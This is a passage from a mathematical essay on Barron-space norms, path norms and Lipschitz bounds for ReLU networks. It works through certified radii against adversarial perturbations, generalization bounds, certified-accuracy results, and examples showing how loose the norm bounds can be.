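where U and W are that block's weight matrices. The state starts as the input, padded with zeros, and the output is α·z for a fixed vector α. As n grows, the steps become shorter, and the network approaches a flow in continuous time from t = 0 to t = 1:

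dz/dt = average of U σ(Wz), f(x) = α·z(1).

The average is over a distribution of weight matrices, which may change with t.

To define a norm, E and colleagues let a second vector N start with every entry equal to 1 and grow according to

dN/dt = A(t)N, where A(t) = average of |U||W|.

The bars here replace each matrix entry by its absolute value. The flow-induced norm of f is the smallest value of |α|·N(1) over all flows that represent f. It is the continuous version of the path norm. E and colleagues say they use the word "norm" loosely and do not check that this quantity is one.

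A Lipschitz bound follows if we compare the two equations. Start the flow at inputs x and y, and let Δ(t) list the absolute differences between the coordinates of the two states. Each entry of Δ(0) is at most ‖x − y‖∞. Since ReLU does not increase distances, Δ grows no faster than A(t)Δ. The entries of A are never negative, so Δ(t) stays below ‖x − y‖∞ N(t) in every coordinate, and

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ |α|·N(1) ‖x − y‖∞.

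For example, with a single coordinate and α = 1, the flow dz/dt = −σ(z) shrinks positive inputs by a factor of e ≈ 2.72 and leaves negative ones unchanged. The Lipschitz constant is 1, but N(1) = e because N does not account for the minus sign. We can represent the same function with α = 1/e and the flow dz/dt = −σ(−z), which stretches negative inputs by a factor of e. The bound is then exactly 1.

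The factor 1/n keeps the norm finite as the number of blocks n grows. With 10 blocks and |U||W| = 1, the path norm is (1 + 1/10)¹⁰ ≈ 2.6, compared with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 without the factor.

Every Barron function has a finite flow-induced norm if the state has at least two more coordinates than the input. For approximation, E and colleagues use a stronger norm that also limits how quickly the weights change from block to block. They obtain a squared error of at most ‖f‖²/n^(1−δ) for any δ between 0 and 1, with a path norm of at most 9‖f‖. However, n must exceed a constant times

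(m⁴D⁶‖f‖⁵(‖f‖ + D)²)^(3/δ),

where D is the number of coordinates of z and m is the number of neurons in a block. For D = 786, m = 1, ‖f‖ = 10 and δ = ½, this expression is about 10¹⁶⁹, so the theorem describes a limit and not networks anyone could build.

E and colleagues' complexity bound has no factor that grows with the number of blocks. It uses another version of the norm, in which N grows at twice the rate. They do not know how the corresponding space relates to the original one. They also show that if residual networks with bounded weights converge at every input, the limit lies in a flow-induced space.

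### The right space is still an open question

Lunk and colleagues limit their October 2026 theorem on adversarial training to networks with one hidden layer. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, they write that no comparable framework exists for deeper feedforward networks, except residual networks. Taken literally, this is too strong, since neural tree spaces have approximation rates, complexity bounds and compactness. But the rates and bounds get worse with depth, and the norm no longer matches weight decay, which the theorem uses as a penalty.

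For ℓ2, the path norm of the network F is at most the product, over its three layers of weights, of the square root of the sum of squared weights. Weight decay controls this product. With one hidden layer, rescaling can always make the corresponding product equal to the path norm. For F, the smallest product that rescaling can reach is about 10.3, while the path norm is 8.49. Equality would require every weight between the hidden layers to be nonzero, but h₁ has no connection to the second neuron. For infinitely wide networks, E and Wojtowytsch leave open whether every function with a finite path norm also has a representation with finite sums of squared weights.

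Heeringa, Spek and Brune (2025), in *Deep Networks are Reproducing Kernel Chains*, also consider the choice of space an open question. They object that the neural tree spaces are limited to ReLU and that fitting N data points may take up to N²ᴸ⁻¹ parameters. Their alternative composes kernels, functions that pair an input with a set of weights, instead of networks. It needs at most N(N + 1)(L + 1) parameters, which for 1,000 data points and L = 3 lowers the limit from 10¹⁵ to about 4 million. Every deep network belongs to their space, but they prove the converse only on a finite set of data points, and a Lipschitz bound also has to cover the inputs between those points.

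### Changing the input or the weights

For a particular trained network, we can use the path norm without choosing a function space. Gonon and colleagues extended it to networks with skip connections, max pooling and biases, though not attention. Their bound limits how much the outputs can change when the weights are fixed and the input changes in ℓ∞, which is the kind of bound we need for adversarial perturbations.

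The path-norm bound takes little compute but can be extremely loose. ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, has about 10⁵³ paths according to *Path-conditioned training* (2026). *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) computed ResNet18's path norm in 15 milliseconds. In the 2023 paper, a bound on the network's errors on new ImageNet photographs was about 30 orders of magnitude too large. That bound concerns generalization, but it is proportional to the path norm and its other factors are modest, so the same path norm would give a uselessly large Lipschitz bound.

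The "Lipschitz bound" in the 2024 paper's title limits how much a network's output changes when its weights change and the input x stays fixed. For two networks with the same architecture, the path metric takes the signed product of the weights along each path and sums the absolute differences between the two networks' products. If no weight changes sign between the networks, their outputs at x differ by at most max(‖x‖∞, 1) times the path metric.

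For example, we can prune F by deleting the weight −1 between h₂ and the first neuron of the second hidden layer. This removes two paths, each with a product of size 1, so the path metric is 2. For inputs between −1 and 1, pruning therefore changes the output by at most 2, and the largest actual change is 4/3. Such a bound is useful for compressing a network, but it does not limit how much an adversarial perturbation can change the output. Pruning reduces the path norm from 12 to 10, but the pruned network's ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant is still 6.

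## From the bound to a guarantee against perturbations

The Lipschitz bound limits how much a perturbation of a given size can change a classifier's score. The predicted class changes only when the score crosses a threshold, so it is guaranteed to stay the same if the largest change the bound allows is smaller than the score's distance from that threshold.

### The certified radius

Take again a score f(x) that is positive for "panda" and negative for anything else. If a perturbation δ changes the answer, f(x) and f(x + δ) are not on the same side of zero, so they differ by at least |f(x)|. The Lipschitz bound limits the same difference to ‖f‖‖δ‖. The perturbation must therefore have size at least

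|f(x)| / ‖f‖,

and no smaller one can change the answer. This is the certified radius at x. Petersen and Zech prove the same statement for an arbitrary Lipschitz constant. We can replace ‖f‖ with any upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, such as the Barron seminorm or, for a trained network, its path norm.

With a margin |f(x)| of 0.5 and a norm of 10, the certified radius is 0.05. A common test for image classifiers allows every colour value to change by up to 8/255. Certifying an input with margin 0.5 against these changes requires a norm of at most 0.5/(8/255), or about 15.9.

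A large margin alone doesn't guarantee robustness, because doubling all the output weights doubles both the margin and the norm. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) shows a CIFAR-10 photograph that a standard network, ResNet-56, classifies with a margin of 10.2. A perturbation of Euclidean length 0.07 removes this margin. For the same photograph, a network built to have a small Lipschitz constant has a certified radius of 0.24.

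A local constant can give a larger radius. If f has Lipschitz constant L on the ball of radius R around x, the certified radius is the smaller of |f(x)|/L and R, since the constant is valid only inside the ball. The two-neuron network from earlier, f(x) = 2σ(x₁ + x₂) − σ(x₁ − x₂), equals 6 at the input (0, 3). The ℓ∞ seminorm of 6 certifies a radius of 1 there. The local constant of 4, valid up to an ℓ∞ distance of 1.5, gives a radius of 6/4 = 1.5. This radius is exact because f reaches zero at (−1.5, 1.5).

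### Several classes

With more than two classes, the network computes a score f_j for each class j and predicts the class c with the highest score. The prediction can change to j only if the difference f_c − f_j falls to zero. This difference is itself a Barron function, so the binary argument applies to it, and the certified radius is the smallest value of

(f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖f_c − f_j‖

over all other classes j. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved a local version for differentiable scores. They used the largest dual norm of the gradient of f_c − f_j near x, and showed that the resulting radius is exact for linear classifiers.

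In a network whose scores share their hidden neurons, we can subtract the output weights for the two classes before computing the path norm. We could also bound the scores separately, since ‖f_c − f_j‖ is at most ‖f_c‖ + ‖f_j‖, but this ignores whatever they have in common and can give a smaller radius. For example, suppose two neurons h₁ and h₂ have input weights of norm 1 and no biases, and the scores are 5h₁ + h₂ and 5h₁ − h₂. Each score has a path norm of 6, so for a margin of 0.5, the separate bounds give a radius of 0.5/12, or about 0.04. The difference is 2h₂, which has a path norm of 2, so subtracting first gives a radius of 0.25.

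Many certificates use a single Lipschitz constant L for the whole vector of scores. If the Euclidean length of the change in that vector is at most L times the size of the perturbation, the difference of two scores changes by at most √2 L times that size, and the certified radius is the margin divided by √2 L. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this for ℓ2 in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, along with a sharper version that uses the difference of two rows of output weights.

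For ℓ∞, where L bounds the largest change in any score, the factor √2 becomes 2, since one score can fall by Lε while another rises by Lε. Anil and colleagues state a weaker requirement, a margin above Lε/2, which appears to be a slip. With a single input x and the scores x and −x, L is 1 and the margin at x = 0.3 is 0.6. Their condition would certify every perturbation smaller than 1.2, but moving x by 0.4 can change the class.

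### Matching the weights to the attack

The radius is measured in the norm dual to the one we used for the weights. If we measured w in ℓ2, as ordinary weight decay does, we get an ℓ2 radius. A perturbation that changes each of the d input coordinates by at most ε has Euclidean length at most ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of r/√d.

This conversion makes the guaranteed radius much smaller for images. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 inputs, so the radius shrinks by a factor of √3,072, or about 55. A margin of 0.5 and an ℓ2-based norm of 10 give an ℓ2 radius of 0.05 but an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.0009, less than a quarter of the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

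The Barron norm of E and colleagues measures w in ℓ1, so it gives an ℓ∞ radius directly. This direct bound is never worse than one converted from ℓ2, and how much better it is depends on the weights. If each neuron takes input from a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, w has at most 27 nonzero entries, and its ℓ1 norm is at most √27 ≈ 5.2 times its ℓ2 norm. In the same example, the ℓ1-based norm is then at most 52 and the ℓ∞ radius is at least 0.0096, about 2.5/255. If every neuron instead takes all 3,072 inputs with weights of equal magnitude, the ℓ1 norm is about 55 times the ℓ2 norm and the two bounds are equal.

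An ℓ∞ radius r also covers every ℓ2 perturbation of length up to r, since no coordinate can change by more than that length. This conversion doesn't shrink the radius by a factor of √d, but the ℓ2 radius it gives may be much smaller than the one from ℓ2 weights.

### The average loss under attack

A certified radius applies to one input. To describe a classifier's performance over a distribution of inputs, we can compare two averages. The ordinary risk R(f) is the expected loss on a random input x with label y. The adversarial risk R_ε(f) is the expected loss after an adversary moves each input by up to ε to maximize the loss.

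Suppose the loss is G-Lipschitz in the score, meaning that a change of t in the score changes the loss by at most Gt. For any x′ within ε of x,

loss(f(x′), y) ≤ loss(f(x), y) + G|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ loss(f(x), y) + Gε‖f‖.

The right side does not depend on x′, so it also bounds the worst loss within ε. Averaging over inputs gives

R(f) ≤ R_ε(f) ≤ R(f) + Gε‖f‖.

In *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2023) prove this for ℓ∞ attacks, with the Lipschitz constant of f in place of ‖f‖. They also show that the adversarial risk of a continuous function equals its ordinary risk on some distribution obtained by moving each input by at most ε.

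For labels of ±1, the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y f(x)) has G = 1. With a norm of 10 and ε = 8/255, an attack raises the hinge risk by at most 0.31. The hinge loss is at least 1 whenever the classifier is wrong, so if the hinge risk without an attack is 0.1, the error rate under attack is at most 41%.

The squared loss has no global Lipschitz constant G, but on the cube [0, 1]ᵈ the score is at most ‖f‖ in absolute value, so with labels of ±1 we can take G = 2(‖f‖ + 1). For a norm of 10, G is 22 and the bound on the increase in loss is 6.9, which is too large to be of much use.

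### From training data to unseen data

We know a network's loss on its training examples, while R(f) is an average over inputs it has not seen. Rademacher complexity connects the two. For the functions with Barron norm at most Q on [0, 1]ᵈ and n examples, E and colleagues bound it by 2Q√(2 ln(2d)/n). Passing the scores through a G-Lipschitz loss multiplies the complexity by at most G, and a standard theorem limits the gap between average training loss and risk to twice the result, plus a small term for unlucky samples. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − p over the choice of training examples, every function with norm at most Q satisfies

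R_ε(f) ≤ training loss + GQ (ε + 4√(2 ln(2d)/n)) + √(ln(1/p)/(2n)).

The norm multiplies both the cost of the attack and the cost of having a limited sample. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, the square root term in the brackets is about 0.075, more than twice 8/255. It would take about 284,000 images to make the two equal. (We have to fix Q before training, or pay a small extra term to cover several values of it.)

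For error rates we can do slightly better by counting margins. Choose some ρ > 0, and use a loss that is 1 for margins y f(x) up to εQ, falls in a straight line to 0 at εQ + ρ, and stays there. An attack can succeed only where this loss is 1. The error rate under attack on new inputs is therefore at most

(share of training examples with margin below εQ + ρ) + (4Q/ρ)√(2 ln(2d)/n) + √(ln(1/p)/(2n)).

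For a binary task on all of CIFAR-10, such as animals against vehicles, with Q = 10 and ε = 8/255, we can set ρ = 5 if 90% of the training images have a margin of at least 5.3. The error rate under attack is then at most 26% with 95% confidence. This condition is demanding because no score can exceed 10. With margins of 0.5, the second term alone is about 4, so the bound is useless, although the same margin still certifies each individual image.

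A held-out test set gives a much tighter guarantee. The certified radius is valid at any input, so we can measure the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a radius of at least ε. With 10,000 test images, the probability that the measured share exceeds the true share by more than 1.2 percentage points is at most 5%. The Rademacher bound remains useful for understanding, without test data, why a small norm should help.

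We can't tell from either bound whether a function with a small norm can fit the data. Work on adversarial excess risk includes this question. This excess is the trained network's adversarial risk minus the lowest adversarial risk in a chosen class of target functions. Liu and colleagues bound it by a generalization error plus an approximation error, which arises when no network in the class used for training equals the target. Earlier analyses mostly assumed that some network in that class equals the target.

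For targets with smoothness α (roughly, α bounded derivatives) and networks with a limited Lipschitz constant, they obtain an excess of order n^(−α/(2d+3α)), up to a logarithmic factor, plus a term proportional to ε that shrinks faster as n grows. With α = 1 and d = 3,072, halving the main term requires 2⁶¹⁴⁷ times as many examples. Halving the Rademacher term for a Barron ball requires only four times as many, because we assumed that the target has a moderate Barron norm.

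Liu and colleagues' bound on the ordinary risk of the same adversarially trained network contains a term of order ε that does not shrink with more data. They read this as evidence that robustness can hurt accuracy. Because it is an upper bound, it is consistent with such a loss but does not prove that one occurs.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only perturbations within the certified radius, measured in the chosen norm. Beyond that radius, an attack may or may not succeed. Even a slight rotation of a picture can be large in that norm and so fall outside the guarantee.

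A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network labels a panda "gibbon" with a large margin, the certificate guarantees that it will give every nearby image the same wrong label, so the model "remains confidently wrong", as Brau and colleagues put it. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. It is a lower bound on the true accuracy under attack, while the accuracy against known attacks is an upper bound, as *LiST* (2026) points out.

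The proof also assumes exact arithmetic. Computers round, so the function a network actually computes has tiny jumps and is not Lipschitz. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) constructs networks for which a certifier issued false certificates on ordinary test images, even though the certifier used exact arithmetic and had been formally proved correct. Constructing such networks requires control over the weights. To fix the problem, Murray keeps the usual Lipschitz constant and adds a separate bound on the rounding error throughout the ball.

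Errors in computing the Lipschitz constant are a more ordinary danger. Many certifiers compute a layer's spectral norm with the power method, which approaches the true value from below. If it stops early, the computed constant is too small and the certified radius is too large. The path norm avoids this problem because it is an explicit sum.

### The expressiveness objection

A function with a limited Lipschitz constant can still classify well if the classes are separated, as Huster, Chiang and Chadha prove in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*. If any two examples from different classes are more than c apart, we can place a cone of height 1 and radius c/2 on each example, pointing up for one class and down for the other. The resulting function has Lipschitz constant 2/c and classifies every example correctly under all perturbations smaller than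 c/2. Their objection that limiting the constant could make a network too rigid to classify well concerns the layer product, not the Lipschitz constant itself.

By their count, 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 0.392 away in ℓ∞ from the nearest image of another class, so there is a classifier with a radius of 0.196, or 50/255, for all of those images. They expect the cone function to generalize poorly. Petersen and Zech show that a ReLU network can achieve the same radius on a training set, with a depth that grows only logarithmically with the number of examples.

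The hard part is proving robustness from the weights. Huster and colleagues take a ReLU network with an ℓ∞ layer product of k and consider its slope along any line through the input space, measuring distance in ℓ∞. They show that the total variation of this slope, plus the sizes of the slopes at the two far ends, is at most 2k. For the absolute value function the sum is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so any such network that computes it has k of at least 2, although the function's Lipschitz constant is 1. For sin x the sum is infinite. When they trained networks with 500 hidden neurons on MNIST, penalizing the layer product enlarged the certified region at first, but stronger penalties reduced accuracy and eventually stopped enlarging the region.

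This objection also applies to the Barron seminorm, which includes the total variation of the slope. Each full period of sin x adds 4 to that variation, while the Lipschitz constant stays at 1.

Anil and colleagues responded by changing the activation function. ReLU sets negative values to zero, which shrinks the gradient, and a later layer with norm at most 1 cannot restore it. Their GroupSort activation instead sorts the values within small groups, which only reorders them and so preserves the length of the gradient. For example, a GroupSort network can compute |x| with two layers of spectral norm 1. The first maps x to (x/√2, −x/√2), sorting gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and the second, with weights (1/√2, −1/√2), returns |x|. Anil and colleagues prove that GroupSort networks with norm-limited layers can approximate every function with Lipschitz constant 1 on a bounded set. Brau and colleagues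 caution that the proof uses ℓ∞ limits on the layers and does not immediately carry over to the ℓ2 limits common in practice.

ReLU can also work if the network has skip connections. For example, the layer x + 2σ(−x) equals |x|. Brau and colleagues report that Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved in 2025 that residual ReLU networks with Lipschitz constant 1 can approximate all such functions that have a single output.

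These results rescue layer-by-layer bounds and leave the Barron norm where it was. However we compute |x|, its Barron seminorm is 2.

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing all scores by a positive number changes no decision. Dividing a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant L therefore gives a network with constant 1 and the same accuracy and robustness. They trained a network with constant 1 to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels. We can likewise divide a Barron function by its norm. A limit on the norm therefore excludes no classifier with a finite norm, but a classifier that needs a large norm will have small margins after the division.

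The training loss then has to favor margins of a suitable size. The usual cross-entropy loss keeps rewarding larger scores, which a network with a fixed Lipschitz constant cannot produce. Béthune and colleagues found that multiplying the scores by an adjustable factor inside the loss controls the trade-off between accuracy and certified radius. With a well-chosen factor, a small network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Tsuzuku and colleagues build the desired radius r into the loss by adding √2 rL to the score of every wrong class during training.

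### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The best recent results come from deep networks in which every layer has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1. LipNeXt (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. It replaces convolutions with shifts of the image, and ReLU with the absolute value of some coordinates. Hu and colleagues compare it with earlier designs, including BRONet (Lai et al., 2025).

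| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | BRONet, certified | LipNeXt, certified | LipNeXt, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 78.3% | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 108/255 | 54.5% | 55.8% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 36/255 | 49.1% | 55.2% | 63.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | 29.0% | 35.0% | 45.5% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | 40.7% | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet, 1 | not reported | 22.4% | 41.0% |

Both networks' CIFAR results used extra computer-generated images in training, as did BRONet's ImageNet results. The ImageNet version of LipNeXt has 2 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues trained a separate model for each radius. At radius 1, the best earlier network in their comparison had a certified accuracy of 14.2%.

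These radii are small by the standards of ℓ∞ attacks. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.65/255, less than one step of an 8-bit colour value. Transformers are mostly absent from such comparisons because standard attention layers are not Lipschitz. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

All of these networks use bounds on the Lipschitz constants of their layers, not on the Barron norm, so we cannot infer from their accuracies how well a Barron-norm certificate would do. An orthogonal matrix with n rows does not stretch any vector, but it can multiply a path norm by as much as √n. In the widest LipNeXt model in the CIFAR experiments, which has 2,896 channels, a single matrix can therefore multiply the path norm by up to about 54.

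## How far the bound exceeds the true sensitivity

A certified radius is inversely proportional to the Barron norm used to compute it, so if the norm is a hundred times the true Lipschitz constant, the radius is a hundred times smaller than the one the true constant would give. For |x| the norm was only twice the Lipschitz constant, but in general the ratio has no upper limit, even for functions of one variable.

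### A wave with many small teeth

A triangle wave on [0, 1] with N teeth has a slope that alternates between 1 and −1. Each tooth is 1/N wide and 1/(2N) high, and the Lipschitz constant is 1 for every N. The slope changes by 2 at each of the N peaks and N − 1 valleys, so the slope's total variation is 4N − 2.

The seminorm is also 4N − 2. It can't be smaller, because each kink needs neurons with their creases there. It need not be larger, as we can show with a formula from Wojtowytsch that builds a function outwards from any starting point, using neurons that tilt to the right on one side and to the left on the other. The formula has an extra term for the slope at the starting point. If we start at a peak, where the slope changes from 1 to −1, we can take that slope to be 0, so the extra term is zero.

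With 100 teeth, the wave is 0.005 high and the seminorm is 398. Suppose we add 0.5 and use the result as a classifier's score. The score stays between 0.5 and 0.505, so no perturbation within [0, 1] changes the class. At an input with score 0.5, the true Lipschitz constant certifies a radius of 0.5, but the seminorm certifies only 0.5/398, or about 0.0013. A local bound certifies a larger radius. An interval of radius 0.025 contains about ten kinks, so the seminorm there is about 20, which certifies a radius of about 0.5/20, or 0.025.

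### The cone and its curved rim

In high dimensions, a single bump is enough to make the bound loose. Wojtowytsch looks for the function with the smallest seminorm among those that equal 1 at the origin and 0 outside the unit ℓ2 ball. We can think of the origin as an input whose label differs from all those around it, such as a mislabelled training example.

Any function that falls from 1 to 0 over a distance of 1 has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1. The cone max(1 − |x|, 0), where |x| is the Euclidean length of x, has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. In one dimension the cone is the hat function, which has seminorm 4. In two or more dimensions it is not in the Barron space.

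The obstacle is the rim, where the slope jumps from −1 to 0 along a curved surface. If a collection of neurons with finite total weight V represented the cone in the plane, then by the jump formula, the neurons whose creases pass through any given point of the rim would have to carry positive weight.

Some individual lines may carry positive weight. At most V/ε lines can have weight ε or more, so only countably many lines have positive weight. Each line meets the circle at most twice, so only countably many points of the circle lie on these lines. At every other point of the circle, the weight must be spread over infinitely many lines through that point. Any two of these other points have only one line in common, and that line has no weight of its own, so the weights at different points do not overlap. Because the total weight is finite, only countably many points can have positive weight.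 The circle has uncountably many points, so no such collection of neurons exists.

The structure theorem of E and Wojtowytsch extends this reasoning to any number of dimensions. Every Barron function is the sum of a continuously differentiable function and at most countably many others, each with kinks only along one flat set, which can be a point, a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. The distance to a sphere or any other smooth curved surface is therefore not a Barron function, because it has a kink all along the surface. The distance to a point, |x|, and the distance to a line or a plane are Barron functions.

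A flat crease also has to run all the way across the domain. The ℓ∞ cone, which is 1 minus the largest |xᵢ|, cut off at 0, has a rim made of flat faces that stop at the edges of a cube. In two or more dimensions, this cone is therefore excluded from Barron space too. Huster, Chiang and Chadha placed cones of this kind on training examples.

The cone is excluded from the space because of where its kinks lie, not because of how much it bends in total. Rezaei and Wojtowytsch prove that on a disc of radius R, the total variation of a Barron function's gradient is at most 2R times the function's Barron norm. The cone's gradient has total variation 4π, half from the rim and half from the curvature of the sides. A Barron function with norm 2π could have the same total variation on a disc of radius 1. In one dimension, finite total bending is enough for membership in the space, but in higher dimensions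 the kinks must also lie in the right places.

### The bump with the smallest norm

Wojtowytsch finds the best bump for every odd dimension d. Averaging a function over all rotations does not raise its seminorm, so at least one solution is radially symmetric. (Whether there are others is open.) We can write a radially symmetric Barron function as

f(x) = average of g(u·x) over all directions u of length 1,

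where g is an even function of one variable with the same seminorm as f. This turns the search for f into a search for g.

In three dimensions, u·x is evenly distributed between −|x| and |x|, so f(x) is the average of g from 0 to |x|. For f to vanish outside the ball, g must be zero beyond 1 and average to zero between 0 and 1. The best g falls from 1 at 0 to −½ at ½, then rises to 0 at 1. At distance r from the origin, this gives

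f = 1 − 3r/2 for r up to ½, and f = (1 − r)²/(2r) for r between ½ and 1.

The steepest slope of f is 3/2. The slope changes of g have sizes 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, so the seminorm is 16, more than ten times the Lipschitz constant.

In higher dimensions, g has to satisfy more conditions of this kind, and the smallest seminorm depends on how well polynomials can approximate a straight line. Let μ be the distribution of slope changes of g on [0, 1], with half of the change at 0. The conditions on g then become

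∫ s dμ(s) = 1 and ∫ s²ᵏ dμ(s) = 0 for every even power 2k from 0 to d − 1.

Let P be any polynomial with only even powers and degree at most d − 1. Its integral against μ is zero, so

1 = ∫ (s − P(s)) dμ(s) ≤ (largest value of |s − P(s)| on [0, 1]) × (total variation of μ).

The total variation of μ is therefore at least 1/E, where E is the smallest error with which such a polynomial can approximate s on [0, 1]. Wojtowytsch shows that some μ attains this lower bound. If we count both sides of the origin, the seminorm of the best bump is 2/E. For d = 3, the best polynomial is s² + ⅛, with an error of ⅛, so the seminorm is again 16.

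Bernstein showed that (d − 1)E approaches about 0.28 as d grows, so the seminorm grows like 7.1d. Wojtowytsch gives the constant as 3.6, which appears to be a slip, since the proof combines Bernstein's constant with half the polynomial's degree. The growth is linear in d with either constant.

The Lipschitz constant grows more slowly than the seminorm, because the neurons of a radially symmetric function point in all directions and their gradients largely cancel. Averaging a neuron with |a|‖w‖ = 1 over all directions leaves a gradient of length at most about 1/√(2πd). The seminorm of every radially symmetric Barron function in high dimension is therefore at least about √(2πd) times its Lipschitz constant. With 785 inputs (one more than MNIST's 784, to make the number odd), this factor is about 70. The function |x| has a seminorm of about 70 and a Lipschitz constant of 1. The best bump has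 a seminorm of about 5,600 and a Lipschitz constant of at most about 80.

Wojtowytsch states in the abstract that the bump's Lipschitz constant grows as √d, but proves only that it grows no faster. The numerical results suggest that √d is right. The area under the radial profile shrank roughly as d^(−0.49), and a profile that starts at height 1 and has area A beneath it must have a slope of at least 1/(2A) somewhere. If this growth continues, weight decay favors a bump much steeper than the cone, so minimizing the norm does not minimize sensitivity, even when the data are fitted exactly.

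### A flat top and a soft edge

A small change to the problem makes the norm explode. Suppose f has to equal 1 on a ball of radius ε around the origin instead of only at the origin. A cone with its top cut off does this with a Lipschitz constant of 1/(1 − ε). For one hidden layer, Wojtowytsch proves that once d is large enough, the norm is at least

ε²√d / (1 − ε²)^((d+1)/2).

For ε = ½, this is about 6 million with 101 inputs and about 10⁵⁰ with 785, while a Lipschitz constant of 2 is enough in both cases.

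The reason is again how well even polynomials can approximate s. On [0, 1], they approximate it poorly near 0, because they would have to match the kink of |s|. When the top of the bump is flat, g is constant on [0, ε], so its slope changes only between ε and 1. On that interval, the error E of approximating s shrinks exponentially with the degree, and the norm grows like 1/E.

Adding a second hidden layer removes the exponential growth but keeps the factor √d. The first layer computes z = (|x| − ε)/(1 − ε), with a seminorm of about √(2πd)/(1 − ε), and the second computes σ(1 − z) − σ(−z), which is 1 for z below 0 and 0 for z above 1. For ε = ½ and 785 inputs, the product of the two seminorms is about 280, which is 140 times the true Lipschitz constant.

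Wojtowytsch notes that this separation between one and two hidden layers is weaker than some others in the literature. It shows only that a network with one hidden layer needs either exponentially many neurons or exponentially large weights.

A classifier's score rarely has to be exactly 1 or exactly 0, and it is not clear how much of this growth remains when we relax those conditions. Wojtowytsch leaves open whether the norm must still grow exponentially if f only has to be at least 1 on the small ball. Relaxing the condition outside the unit ball can lower the seminorm a great deal. E and Wojtowytsch show that the function 1/√(1 + |x|²) has a Barron norm of order √d, by writing it as an average of bell curves exp(−(v·x)²/2) over random vectors v. From their construction, we get a seminorm of at most 2.43√d. If we replace x by 9.95x, the function is 1 at the origin and at most 0.1 outside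 the unit ball. For 785 inputs, its seminorm is then at most about 680, compared with 5,600 for the bump that is exactly 0 outside the ball. Its Lipschitz constant is 3.8, so the bound is still far from tight.

### Lipschitz functions that are hard to approximate

A large or infinite norm would matter less if we could always find a nearby function with a moderate one. E and Wojtowytsch (2020), in *Kolmogorov Width Decay and Poor Approximators in Machine Learning*, prove that in high dimension some Lipschitz functions have no such function nearby. Their argument compares how well a finite sample of inputs represents Lipschitz functions with how well it represents functions of moderate norm.

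Suppose we estimate a function's average over the cube [0, 1]ᵈ from its values at n points. By the Rademacher bound that we used for unseen data, there is a single choice of points for which the error is at most 4√(2 ln(2d)/n) for every function with Barron norm at most 1.

For any choice of n points, the estimate is far off for some Lipschitz function. Let φ(x) be the ℓ∞ distance from x to the nearest of the n points. This function has Lipschitz constant 1 and is zero at every point, so the estimate of its average is 0. But small cubes around the points cover only a small part of the large cube, so the true average of φ is at least c·n^(−1/d), where c is close to ½ for large d. For d = 784, this lower bound hardly decreases as we add points, and even with 10³⁰⁰ points the average distance is still above 0.2.

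Now suppose that a function f with Barron norm t differs from φ by at most e at every input. The sampling error for φ is then at most the sampling error for f plus 2e, which gives

c·n^(−1/d) ≤ 4t√(2 ln(2d)/n) + 2e.

With n = 10³⁰⁰, d = 784 and e = 0.1, this requires a norm t above 10¹⁴⁶. Choosing the best n for each t shows that the error e cannot fall faster than about t^(−2/(d−2)), the rate given earlier for deep networks.

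The function φ changes with n, but in more than four dimensions E and Wojtowytsch also construct a single Lipschitz function that is hard to approximate at infinitely many values of t. They extend the result to mean-square error by replacing the value at each point with an average over a small ball around it. They conjecture that functions with any fixed number of continuous derivatives could replace the Lipschitz functions.

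These are worst cases. The function φ in the example has a separate dip at each of 10³⁰⁰ points, and the theorem gives no reason to think that a useful image classifier resembles it. The theorem does, however, rule out any general bound on the norm in terms of the Lipschitz constant, even if we allow a moderate approximation error.

### Smoothing preserves the Lipschitz constant

We can still approximate every Lipschitz function on a bounded domain by Barron functions if we accept enormous norms. The usual method is to extend the function beyond the domain without raising its Lipschitz constant L, then mollify it, which means replacing the value at each point by a weighted average of the values within distance ε. This changes the values by at most Lε. The gradient of the smoothed function is an average of the original gradients, so its length is at most L. The smoothed function is also infinitely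 differentiable, so it agrees on the domain with some Barron function.

Smoothing a robust Lipschitz classifier therefore always gives a function in the Barron space with nearly the same margins and no larger a Lipschitz constant. But a certificate based on the smoothed function's norm may still be worthless, because that norm can grow quickly as ε shrinks. Wojtowytsch's upper bound on the norm grows as ε^(−(d+1)), so halving ε multiplies the bound by 2^(d+1). For the hardest Lipschitz functions, the sampling argument shows that the norm must grow at least roughly as fast as ε^(−(d−2)/2). If the original function lies outside the space, as the cone does, the norms of its smoothed versions must grow without bound, because if they stayed bounded, the original function would lie in the space.

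Rezaei and Wojtowytsch use mollification to study energies, which assign a number to each function and which physical systems or numerical methods try to minimize. Many energies have the form

J(u) = ∫ F(x, u(x), ∇u(x)) dx

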